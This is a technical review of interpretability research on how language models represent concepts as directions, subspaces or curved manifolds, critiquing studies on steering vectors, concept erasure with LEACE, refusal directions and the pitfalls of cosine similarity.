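To test whether the two larger models use the circles, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the top five principal components at the day's token to the ideal circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

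The fitted circle is weaker evidence than it looks. A linear map from six dimensions can send the corners of any seven-cornered simplex exactly onto a circle, and a map from five will usually come close, so the regression could find a circle that wasn't in the model. But Engels and colleagues also tried the autoencoder's plane, found without fitting a circle to the labels. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, intervening on this plane shifted the preference between the original and the new answer nearly as far as intervening on the fitted plane, to −2.01 compared with −2.58 (lower is stronger). When they reused both layer 8 probes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted one gave 0.03.

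None of these comparisons includes the best single direction. Engels and colleagues found more direct evidence for two dimensions by moving the activation to many points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer followed the angle of the point, which depends on both coordinates. The model also placed "very late on Monday" nearer to Tuesday, as we would expect if the circle represented time continuously.

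Days and months are therefore good examples of concepts that need a plane, but it is less clear how many others do. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features of this kind, and don't know whether such features are rare, most have more than two dimensions, or the search missed them.

### Several directions for one label

A method can also return several directions for a concept that has only one, for instance when the label mixes several concepts. If the texts that a dataset labels "professional" are both more polite and longer than the rest, repeated probing may return one direction for politeness and another for length. The plane they span would reflect how someone labelled the data, and the model may have no concept of professionalism.

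Another explanation is that the directions are all noisy estimates of a single direction. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe that probe directions vary with the training data. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts with the concept and 5,000 without it. They drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a logistic probe, and repeated this 1,000 times. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 1,000 weight vectors and used vectors sampled near its mean. They call the result a Gaussian Concept Subspace, and report that its vectors made film reviews more joyful while keeping the text fluent, and did this better than a difference in means or a single probe.

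Despite its name, this distribution is better understood as describing uncertainty about one direction, and isn't a subspace in the sense used here. Its covariance is diagonal, with a separate variance for each of the d coordinates, so it spreads in every direction and isn't low-rank. All 1,000 probes also share one target and one pool of texts, so the spread between them comes from resampling and should shrink as each sample grows. The distribution's success at steering fits this reading, since the average of 1,000 noisy probes should estimate the direction better than any one of them.

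More data can therefore separate noise from the other two explanations. If a researcher fits the directions on separate samples of increasing size, noisy estimates of a single direction will converge on it, while fits to a real plane will keep recovering the same plane, even if the basis vectors differ. To tell a mixed label from a concept with several dimensions, the researcher needs data in which the suspected ingredients vary independently. If the label mixes politeness with length, for example, adding short polite texts and long rude ones should make it possible to find one coordinate that tracks politeness and another that tracks length, and intervening on either should not affect the other. If no rotation separates the coordinates, and changing the concept on new inputs still requires intervening on all of them, the concept probably has several dimensions. This test can only detect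 ingredients that the researcher chose to vary.

### How many directions to keep

Whatever the method, researchers have to choose the subspace's rank, usually by fitting subspaces of increasing rank, scoring each on held-out inputs, and stopping where the score levels off. Comparing the result with random subspaces of the same rank shows how much of the score comes from rank alone. In a d-dimensional space, a random subspace of rank k contains on average k/d of a vector's squared length, which is small when d is in the thousands. But intervening on the subspace can have effects that this fraction doesn't predict.

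*One mechanism for many mental spaces* uses this approach in its experiment on paintings and reality. In Qwen2.5-3B, subspaces learned with DAS switched the model to the painting's value on 88.3% of new items at rank 1, 96.7% at rank 2 and 100% at rank 4, so ranks 8 and 16 could not improve on this. The baseline for a random direction was 58.3%. It is this high because inserting even an arbitrary part of the source activation leaks some of the answer.

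These numbers come from a single training run, so they don't establish that the concept needs more than one dimension. Over three runs, rank 1 averaged 0.96 and ranged from 0.88 to 1.00. The published curve therefore starts near the lowest of these scores, and at least one run reached full control with a single direction. The only random control in this comparison also has rank 1, so we can't tell how much the random baseline rises with rank.

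A harder test in the same study gives better evidence for several dimensions. It trains a subspace on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, and applies it unchanged to others, such as beliefs or the past. A score of 0 means the subspace works no better than a random one of equal rank, and 1 means it works as well as it does on the kind of context it was trained on. Rank 4 scored within 0.06 of rank 8 in all three models. Reducing the rank to 2 lowered the score by 0.14 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.22 in Pythia-2.8B, but did not lower it in Falcon3-3B. In Pythia, one direction was enough for control in contexts about paintings, but a subspace that worked across contexts needed about four. The right rank depends on the range of inputs the subspace must cover.

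The number of dimensions also depends on the estimator. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) studies how four models represent the language of a maths problem, using the same problems in 11 languages. One estimator averages the activations for each language and takes the span of the differences between these averages. By the argument above, 11 averages give at most 10 dimensions. The other estimator subtracts each problem's average over its translations, scales what remains to a fixed length, and takes the principal components. It is not limited to 10 dimensions.

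Punglia and colleagues scored both by projection share, the fraction of a vector's squared length that lies in the subspace. The vectors were differences between translations of the same new problem. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, the averages went as follows:

| Subspace | Rank | Projection share |
|---|---|---|
| Language means | 10 | 43.1% |
| Within-problem | 10 | 47.9% |
| Within-problem | 20 | 56.5% |
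| Within-problem | 100 | 74.0% |
| Random | 100 | 2.8% |

The first estimator gives a rank of 10 because there were 11 languages. The second gives no clear place to stop, since the share was still rising well past rank 20. Neither estimator clearly gives the dimension of "language". Translation also changes the wording and how the text splits into tokens, so some of the extra dimensions may reflect those changes.

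The random control is easy to beat here. The top principal components of all the activations, computed without language labels, are a harder control. On a second set of problems, at the layers where the language means captured least, these components had a higher projection share than the means in two of the four models (26.5% versus 24.0% in one, 34.6% versus 32.8% in the other). Much of what a language subspace captures may therefore be large variation in the activations, whatever its cause.

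Removing the subspaces didn't remove the information about language either. A new linear probe trained after the removal still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time, at every rank tested. This is consistent with the k − 1 argument. Removing all the differences between the means prevents a linear probe from distinguishing the languages, but only on the data used to compute the means. Punglia and colleagues estimated the subspaces on machine-translated competition problems and trained the probes on professionally translated school problems, where the means evidently differ in other directions too.

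Measuring behaviour gave yet another rank. Punglia and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B with 37 settings and counted answers that were both correct and in the language of the question. The best setting changed only one direction at each layer, weakening it in the middle layers and strengthening it in the later ones. It raised the score from 62.6% to 64.2%, although they chose the setting using the same problems they used to calculate that score. A rank-10 edit gave the most correct answers, but nearly a fifth of its responses were in the wrong language.

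### Does a larger subspace always look better?

One objection is that larger subspaces capture more by default. If U lies inside U′, every vector has at least as large a projection share in U′ as in U, and at rank d the share is 100%. High capture is therefore weak evidence for a subspace of several directions unless the comparison penalizes size.

Some tests impose such a penalty by themselves. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, consider random steps of fixed length ρ inside a subspace U of rank r. If a is the direction that improves performance and P_U a is its projection onto U, the component of a step along a has variance

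ρ²|P_U a|² / r

Adding irrelevant dimensions increases the subspace's rank r but leaves the projection unchanged, so the typical signal falls as 1/√r. This was tested on small language models that had forgotten a task, by sampling random changes to the weights and keeping the best. A rank-10 subspace containing about 77% of the change needed to recover the task gave an average gain of 0.165. A rank-16 subspace containing all of it gave 0.134, and adding another 16 largely irrelevant dimensions reduced the gain to 0.055. The last drop is larger than the formula predicts, but the three gains are in the predicted order.

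This result concerns random search over weights and carries over only partly to activations. It should apply to steering with random vectors from a subspace, but it doesn't apply to an interchange intervention, which copies every coordinate in the subspace at full size. The drawback of extra dimensions in that case is that they also copy other properties of the source.

A low rank can also be an artifact of a small sample, because a few dozen samples can span at most a few dozen dimensions, however many the concept has. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko checked for this by replacing each measured gradient with a random vector of the same length and estimating the rank again. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the real gradients had a clearly lower rank than the random ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the two ranks were nearly the same, so the apparent low rank there may only reflect the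 small sample size.

### Curves and local regions

Even with the right rank, a flat subspace can be a loose description of a feature. The circle of days lies in a plane, but most points in that plane don't correspond to any day. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) describe features as curved sets of points, or manifolds. They reanalysed the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 and found a single curve that bends through several dimensions. When they ranked the years by distance along the curve from 1900, the rank correlation with the true order was above 0.99. They also found that the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B bend into a third dimension, which flat plots had hidden.

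A feature can be one-dimensional, in that one number locates a point on it, even though the smallest flat subspace containing it has more than one dimension. Modell and colleagues suggest why a network might bend a line like this. If later layers read the feature through linear projections and need only the year z, an arc in a plane is enough. If they also need z², for example to pick out years near the middle of the century, the representation needs a separate coordinate for it. In their construction, making every polynomial up to degree p available takes p + 2 dimensions, or four for quadratics. A probe for the year could then succeed with one direction even though the curve spans four dimensions.

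Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replace the single flat subspace with many local ones. They divide activation space into as many as 32,000 regions and model an activation in region k as

h ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ span a subspace that belongs to that region alone, and z gives the position within it. On a circle, each region would cover a short arc, and its subspace would be close to the tangent line there. The local rank would be 1, though the circle as a whole needs 2. In their models every region has rank 10, which they chose partly to keep training manageable, so it isn't a measurement of local dimension.

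Concepts often spread over several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, a language model labelled 61% as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. For instance, regions for happiness and surprise were part of a larger neighbourhood of emotions.

Whether this description works better than one flat subspace depends on the task. In changing which continent Gemma-2-2B assigns to a city, a selection of region centres and local directions scored 85.7%, slightly above the 84.2% for DAS, which uses a single flat subspace. The centres alone did just as well. On a task about the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, DAS scored 92%, compared with 80% for the centres and local directions together and 39% for the centres alone.

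## The case that no direction or subspace is unique

The single-direction and subspace views both assume that one particular direction or subspace is the right one for a concept. A third view is that the usual evidence, such as steering results and probe accuracies, can't identify it, because many other directions or subspaces would pass the same tests. This could be true even if the network represents the concept in one definite way.

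### Steering vectors that act alike

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for steering. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If we add a small push αv to the activation at some layer, the logits change by approximately αJv. Here J is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per dimension of the activation, and each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one coordinate. Suppose that some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Then

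J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. Any multiple of v₀ would also work, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v, and they can point in very different directions. If v and v₀ are perpendicular and equally long, v + 10v₀ has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with v.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that v₀ exists. J has tens of thousands of rows and only a few thousand columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee that it sends any nonzero vector to zero. J also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Adding prompts can shrink the set of vectors that have no effect on any of them, but can't enlarge it. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this set stays large because all prompts depend on the same few dimensions.

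They support this by counting the dimensions along which activations vary and treating the rest as having no effect on the output. In an early layer, activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably along 57 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But 200 activations can't span more than 200 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions and 90% of Qwen's would have looked unused regardless of how the models work. The published fractions of unused dimensions, 94.3% and 86.1%, are below even these minimums. The counts imply 98.6% and 93.2%. Dividing the counts by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions would explain the discrepancy.

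A bigger problem than the arithmetic is that Venkatesh and Kurapath treat the dimensions with little variation as the ones that J sends to zero, which they acknowledge they did not check. Pushing activations along a direction can have a large effect even if they normally vary little along it. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the best direction for intervening on birth year has thousands of times less variance than the first principal component.

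### Do the equivalent vectors do anything?

Their experiments cover five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models. For each trait, they computed a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts, added it at the middle layer, and had a classifier score the resulting text. They compared two steering vectors by their effect size, which is the difference between the average scores, divided by the standard deviation. They counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

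Adding a random vector perpendicular to v gave an average effect size of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The first principal component of the activations on the same prompts had a cosine similarity with v between −0.54 and 0.32, but the effect size was never above about 0.25. The cosine similarity was furthest from zero for sentiment in Llama, at −0.54, where the effect size was 0.19.

The negative sign in that case means little, because a principal component has no natural sign and the same calculation could have returned +0.54. The small effect size is also ambiguous, because it compares the two steered outputs with each other and not with the unsteered output. Two vectors that did nothing would also give a small effect size. One simple explanation for partly opposite vectors producing similar sentiment is that neither changed it much.

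The test with random vectors has a different problem. It should succeed even if each trait has exactly one direction. Suppose the formality of the output depends on the activation only through gᵀh, for a single vector g. Adding a random vector u to v changes the effect from gᵀv to gᵀv + gᵀu. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with g, so the extra term is small unless u is much longer than v.

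The logits provide a stricter test, because here the added vector is as long as v. Adding it moved the logits 54–105% as far as steering with v had, whereas a vector with no effect on the output would have left them unchanged.

Venkatesh and Kurapath still read the logits as evidence of equivalence, because this movement is only 0.47–0.73 times the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length. But the low ratio comes from the choice of comparison and isn't evidence that the added vector is harmless. Replacing v with a random vector both removes v and adds something else, while the perturbed version keeps v, so the ratio would usually be below 1 anyway. If the two changes to the logits are roughly perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem predicts a distance of √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135 for formality in Llama, close to the measured distance of 137.

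Some of the trait scores also differ by more than the threshold. Across 50 random directions, the average effect size was 0.24–0.29 for politeness in Llama and for sentiment in both models. In another test it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but extra noise in the scores should make the effect size smaller, because calculating it involves dividing by the standard deviation.

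### What steering can identify

A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. If a trait depends only on gᵀh, adding any vector v with the same value of gᵀv to h changes the trait equally, and these vectors form a flat set of d − 1 dimensions. We therefore learn about v's component along g from successful steering, but very little about its other components.

However, for small pushes on a given prompt, g is unique, because it is the gradient of the trait's score with respect to the activation. This resembles the definition by Park and colleagues, in which one vector is used to read a concept and another to change it. Someone who believes that each concept has one direction can reply that g is that direction and v is one of many ways to move along it. That would require g to stay roughly the same across prompts, which these experiments don't test.

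Another reply is to choose the shortest vector that has the desired effect, which is parallel to g and therefore unique. But which vector is shortest depends on the coordinates used to measure length. Even a unique g might not show how the network normally works, because an intervention can change the trait through a pathway that the unedited network doesn't use.

### Two ways to find gender in BERT

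For probing, the best evidence against uniqueness comes from Naowarat and colleagues, who propose four measures of how well a subspace represents a concept. Retention is the accuracy of a probe for the concept when it is given only the part of the activation inside the subspace. Leakage is the accuracy of a probe given only what is left after the subspace is removed. The other two measures use a second concept, such as profession when the subspace is for gender. Purity is the error rate of a profession probe inside the gender subspace, and interference is its error rate after that subspace is removed. An ideal gender subspace has high retention and purity and low leakage and interference.

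They applied the measures to BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They used separate data to find the subspaces, train the probes and test them. The table gives the gender results, in percent, for the original model and for versions fine-tuned to predict professions. The covariance method removes the line along the difference in means.

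| Method | Retention, original | Leakage, original | Retention, fine-tuned | Leakage, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 92.7 |
| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.9 | 67.8 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 95.9 | 68.5 |
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 55.3 | 96.1 |

A probe trained to predict gender from the original model's full activations scores 99.1%, and always guessing the more common gender scores 53.5%. The subspaces found by logistic regression and LEACE therefore both retain gender fully. But removing the logistic regression subspace leaves almost all the information about gender, while removing the LEACE subspace leaves little that a linear probe can use.

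A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the average activations for two groups differ by (1, 1), with independent noise of variance 0.01 in the first coordinate and 0.09 in the second. The best linear probe gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate, so its weights point along (9, 1). That direction identifies the group almost perfectly. Removing it still leaves a difference along the perpendicular direction, where a probe is right about 93% of the time. The direction between the two means, (1, 1), identifies the group about 99.9% of the time, but removing it leaves no difference between the means.

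High retention therefore doesn't show that a subspace is unique. Random subspaces retained little, though, so not every line works. The argument is also limited by the fine-tuned model, where the difference in means retained only 72.9%, far less than logistic regression did. Two lines that are interchangeable for reading gender in one model may not be in another.

Even a subspace with little leakage can be a questionable choice, because removing it can interfere with other concepts. Removing LEACE's profession subspace made a probe for profession no better than guessing, but it also raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Removing the logistic regression's subspace left gender intact, but a probe could still identify the profession 63.8% of the time. Some professions in the data presumably have more women than others, so removing all the differences between professions also removes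 some information about gender. Which subspace is better depends on whether leakage or interference matters more for the question at hand.

### What LEACE guarantees

Linear erasure requires equal group means, but as *LEACE* notes, this condition alone is far from determining a unique edit. For two groups whose means differ by δ, and activations shifted so that their overall average is zero, any edit of the form

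r(h) = h − (aᵀh / aᵀδ) δ

makes the means equal, as long as aᵀδ isn't zero. The data determine the direction δ to remove, but they leave open the vector a, which decides how much of δ to subtract from each activation. Ordinary projection uses a = δ. *LEACE* uses the a that changes the activations least. The average squared change is

|δ|² aᵀΣa / (aᵀδ)²

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ is invertible, this is smallest when a is parallel to Σ⁻¹δ. The length of δ only multiplies the result, so the same a is best however we measure length.

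Σ⁻¹δ is also the direction of the least-squares probe, so for a yes-or-no concept, LEACE measures the concept with that probe and removes it along the difference in means. This explains why LEACE combines high retention with low leakage. It is misleading to ask which single line LEACE found, because it uses two vectors that are parallel only in special cases.

The guarantee applies to the data used to compute the means. Naowarat and colleagues tested how well it carries over to new speakers by using LEACE to remove speaker identity from HuBERT, a speech model. They fitted LEACE to 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. A probe could still identify the speaker 54.4% of the time, compared with 2.7% for guessing. When they fitted LEACE to the test speakers, the probe's accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

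Fitting LEACE to more speakers, 1,172 in all, reduced leakage to 39.7% at the same rank of 40, and raising the rank to 500, out of 768 dimensions, reduced it to 6.9%. But the larger subspace also contained much more information about phones, the individual speech sounds. The error rate of a phone probe inside it fell from 89.0% to 30.2%. A new sample of speakers brings new differences between voices, so a subspace fitted to one sample may not be the subspace for speaker identity in general.

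LEACE can also leave a concept readable within subgroups of the data it was fitted to. In He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the example is chest X-rays. Patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube, and a hospital might want to share data that reveal the diagnosis but not the tube. Suppose an edit makes the average activation the same with and without a tube within each diagnosis. Call these averages m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for the rest. If the share of patients with a collapsed lung is higher by β among those with a tube, the overall averages with and without a tube differ by

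β(m₁ − m₀)

LEACE forces this difference to be zero. Since β isn't zero, the edit can satisfy both conditions only if m₁ = m₀, and then a linear probe can no longer read the diagnosis. So an edit that keeps the diagnosis linearly readable can't hide the tube both overall and within each diagnosis. He and colleagues found that, after LEACE, a probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They propose a version that equalises the means within each diagnosis instead. The two versions remove different directions, and which one represents "chest tube" depends on whether the comparison is between all patients or between patients with the same diagnosis.

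### Refusal: distinct directions with similar effects

Refusal of harmful requests is the best-known case of a behavior with a single direction, but models also refuse for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference in means for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests for hate speech, questions with missing information, and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between the 11 directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions estimated for the same kind of refusal from separate samples of prompts had average similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences.

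The comparison prompts explain some of the differences between the directions. Ten of the directions use the same pool of harmless prompts, while the direction for mistaken refusals uses its own. The similarity of −0.06 involves that direction, and the lowest similarity among the other ten is 0.13.

Despite these differences, Joad and colleagues report that steering towards refusal has nearly the same result with every direction. As the steering strength increases, the model refuses more of both harmless requests and those it should refuse. The main results are weak evidence for this similarity. At the strength they used for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of both kinds of request whichever direction they added, which left little room for differences between directions to show.

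Weaker pushes are more informative. At a strength of 30, the model refused 91–99% of the requests it should refuse, but it also refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. Some of this range reflects how strongly each direction acts. The direction for requests that humanize the model needed a strength of 60 to reach refusal rates of 100% and 66%, close to the 98% and 66% that the direction for help with crimes reached at 30. The two directions may produce a similar trade-off at different strengths. The baseline is puzzling, because a push towards refusal shouldn't reduce refusals. The test set was built so that the unsteered model refuses half of the harmless requests, yet at a strength of 10 the model refused only 20–29% of them.

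Similar effects wouldn't rule out a single underlying direction. Two vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 0.75 with a third can have a similarity as low as 0.125 with each other. Each of the 11 directions could therefore contain a large component along one shared refusal direction, plus a component specific to its kind of refusal.

The directions also differ in the reasons the model gives for refusing. Another language model sorted Gemma's refusals by reason. Steering with the humanizing direction produced only refusals about the model's limitations, while the direction for inappropriate topics produced only refusals about safety. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the humanizing direction most often produced safety refusals (48%). Whether two steering vectors count as equivalent depends on which features of the output the researcher compares, such as whether the model refuses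 or the reason it gives.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. It defines a behavior's steering dimensionality as the number of directions at which control stops improving. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough to control refusals prompted by safety concerns. For refusals in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline every request, even five directions were not enough for reliable control.

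They also report that distinct directions controlled safety refusal about equally well, but some of these directions may have been almost the same. They extracted directions in three ways. With a single cluster, the clustering method returns the difference in means. The first singular vector of the same differences, computed without subtracting their average, will be close to the difference in means if the average is large. Principal component analysis subtracts the average first, so it is the most likely of the three to find a different direction. Its direction worked in Qwen but not in Llama.

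The contrast between one dimension and more than five is also less clear than it looks. Wang and colleagues found the safety directions by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, but the general ones by comparing refusing and helpful responses to the same prompt. The second comparison may capture what a written refusal looks like rather than the decision to refuse. And although one successful direction shows that one dimension can be enough, the failure of a few five-dimensional subspaces doesn't show that every such subspace would fail.

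The angles between refusal directions are also not enough to determine how many separate mechanisms there are, because *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that perpendicular directions can still affect each other under intervention.

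## What cosine similarity measures and how it misleads

The cosine similarities between the 11 refusal directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. To interpret numbers like these, we need to know how similar two unrelated directions would be.

### What unrelated vectors give

Cosine similarity is uᵀv / (|u||v|). If both vectors have length 1 and we rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, so if v is random, each square is 1/d on average. The cosine averages zero, and its typical size is therefore 1/√d, or about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B.

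This makes it easy to misjudge a cosine of 0.3. It is about 19 times the typical size for random vectors, and the largest cosine among a million random pairs would be only about 0.08. Yet the vectors look nearly unrelated, because the angle between them is 73 degrees and only 9% of v's squared length lies along u. Unrelated vectors have a cosine near zero by default, so a value near zero isn't evidence that training has pushed two concepts apart.

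The 0.016 figure assumes that every direction is equally likely, but concept directions come from activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions in its data, out of 8,192. If we split texts into two groups at random and subtract one group's mean activation from the other's, the result will lie mostly in those same dimensions. If there are 100 of them and activations vary equally along each, two such meaningless vectors have a typical cosine of 0.1, and 0.3 is only three times that. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the vectors gives a fairer baseline than 0.016.

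The choice of baseline can change a conclusion. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) used a score to test whether concept directions lie mostly where a model's word vectors vary little. The average score was on the side of zero that indicates this in all 17 models. But random directions also scored on that side, and concept directions scored further from zero than random ones in only 13 models.

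### Noise lowers the cosine

Estimation error can lower the cosine similarity between two estimates of the same direction. Suppose two researchers estimate a direction s from separate samples and get s + n₁ and s + n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are independent errors. In thousands of dimensions, these errors are nearly perpendicular to s and to each other, so the dot product of the two estimates is about |s|². If each error is as long as s, each estimate has a squared length of about 2|s|², and the cosine between them is about 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees.

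We can measure this effect by splitting the data for one concept in half, estimating the direction from each half, and taking the cosine ρ. For two concepts A and B, the expected cosine between estimates of the same quality is

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(ρ_A ρ_B)

The square root is the noise ceiling, the highest cosine we should expect even if A and B have the same direction. The final estimates normally use all the data, which halves the variance of the noise, so we should first replace each ρ with 2ρ / (1 + ρ).

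For example, probe weights for English text in one model had a cosine of only 0.516 when fitted on separate halves of the data. The ceiling for two probes of that quality, each fitted on a full dataset, is about 0.68. An observed cosine of 0.4 would then suggest a true cosine of about 0.59. Differences in means had a cosine of 0.858 between the same halves, so their ceiling is about 0.92.

The correction assumes the errors are independent, which fails if the two estimates share any data. It is also less reliable for probes than for averages, because a probe's expected weights can change with the amount of training data. It removes only random error. If every text about honesty in a dataset is also formal, the estimates from both halves will contain the same mixture of honesty and formality.

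### A shared component raises it

Activations are rarely centred on zero. If each activation is a common mean m plus a deviation one third as long, two activations whose deviations are perpendicular to m and to each other have a cosine similarity of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Subtracting m from both activations first reduces the cosine to zero.

A difference in means cancels the common mean, but it can bring in a shared component of its own. Consider two concepts with mean activations a and b, both compared with the same control mean c. Suppose that, measured from the centre of the data, the three means are equally long and perpendicular to one another, so nothing connects the two concepts. Then

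(a − c)ᵀ(b − c) = |c|²

because the other products are zero. Each difference has a length of √2|c|, so the cosine is 0.5. Using fresh control examples for each concept doesn't help, because both samples have the same mean c.

Some of the similarity between the refusal directions may arise in this way, since ten of the eleven share one pool of harmless prompts.

### Directions along which activations hardly vary

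Cosine similarity gives every dimension the same importance, including those in which activations barely move. Take two probes in a two-dimensional activation space, with weights

w_A = (1, 3), w_B = (1, −3)

Consider two linear probes that return h₁ + 3h₂ and h₁ − 3h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the coordinates of the activations. The cosine between their weight vectors is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, an angle of about 143°. Suppose h₁ has a variance of 100, h₂ has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The probe outputs then have a covariance of 100 − 9 × 0.01 = 99.91 and a variance of 100.09 each, so their correlation is 0.998. The probes are almost interchangeable on this data. The negative cosine comes entirely from h₂, which contributes about 0.1% of the variance in either probe's output.

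The covariance-weighted cosine avoids this problem. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, it is

w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The covariance between the outputs w_Aᵀh and w_Bᵀh is w_AᵀΣw_B, and their variances are the two terms under the square roots. The covariance-weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' outputs, which is 0.998 in this example. Because Σ describes variation around the mean, a shared mean doesn't affect this cosine either.

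The weighted cosine gained attention when *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reported that it predicts how well truth probes transfer between datasets, with an R² of 0.98. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the test to three models and 24 datasets, including gender classification and general language benchmarks. They trained a probe on one dataset, measured its AUROC on another, and computed its weighted cosine with a probe trained on that second dataset. A linear fit of AUROC against the weighted cosine had an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition. With the plain cosine, R² fell as low as 0.06, on the general benchmarks. Weighting each coordinate by its own variance but ignoring correlations between coordinates gave an R² of 0.002 on those benchmarks.

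Plotting the weighted cosine between the two probes against the first probe's AUROC gives almost a straight line, because both values level off at a similar rate as the first probe separates the classes better. Let s be the gap between the two classes' average outputs from the first probe, divided by the standard deviation within a class. With equally common classes and normally distributed outputs, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the second probe separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). At s = 1 these formulas give an AUROC of 0.76 and a cosine of 0.45, and at s = 2 they give 0.92 and 0.71.

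The result has limited use for prediction. A good probe trained on the second dataset nearly reproduces that dataset's labels, so correlating another probe with it is close to correlating that other probe with the labels. Anyone who has the labels can measure the AUROC directly. The high correlation also depends on the kind of reference vector. On the truth datasets, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79 when Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used differences in means as references.

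A high weighted cosine also doesn't show that two probes detect the same concept, since probes for politeness and length will have correlated outputs wherever polite texts tend to be long. The variances, and therefore the weighted cosine, can differ between datasets. If the second coordinate in the example had a variance of 25 on another dataset, the weighted cosine between the same two probes would be −0.38.

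### The same network in other coordinates

Suppose we replace every activation h at some layer with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and multiply the weights that read it by A⁻¹. The network's output doesn't change, but the concept vectors do. A steering vector v is a displacement between activations, so it becomes Av. A probe has to return the same number as before, so its weights become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. Then

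(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Av) = wᵀA⁻¹Av = wᵀv

so adding v still changes the probe's output by the same amount. Cosines between two steering vectors, or between two probes, have no such protection. Let A stretch the second coordinate by a factor of 10, and start with the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). If they are steering vectors, they become (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a cosine of −0.98. If they are probe weights, they become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98.

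*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies common measures by which changes of coordinates leave their values unchanged. The table classifies the quantities discussed here in the same way.

| Quantity | Adding a constant to all activations | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two activations | changes | same | same | changes |
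| Cosine between two differences in means | same | same | same | changes |
| Length of a steering vector | same | same | changes | changes |
| Effect of a steering vector on a probe, wᵀv | same | same | same | same |
| Covariance-weighted cosine between two probes | same | same | same | same |

The last row follows because the measure is the correlation between two outputs, and a change of coordinates doesn't change either output.

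Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, changed the coordinates of the last hidden layer in trained image classifiers without changing any predictions. The cosine between pairs of activations moved by an average of 0.13 in a small network for handwritten digits and 0.05 in a convolutional network. On average, between 8 and 9 of each activation's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. (Cain says that 28% of neighbours changed, but the overlap score behind that figure, 0.72, implies about 16%.) These results depend on the matrices used to change the coordinates, so we can't use them to estimate how far off cosines are in ordinary networks.

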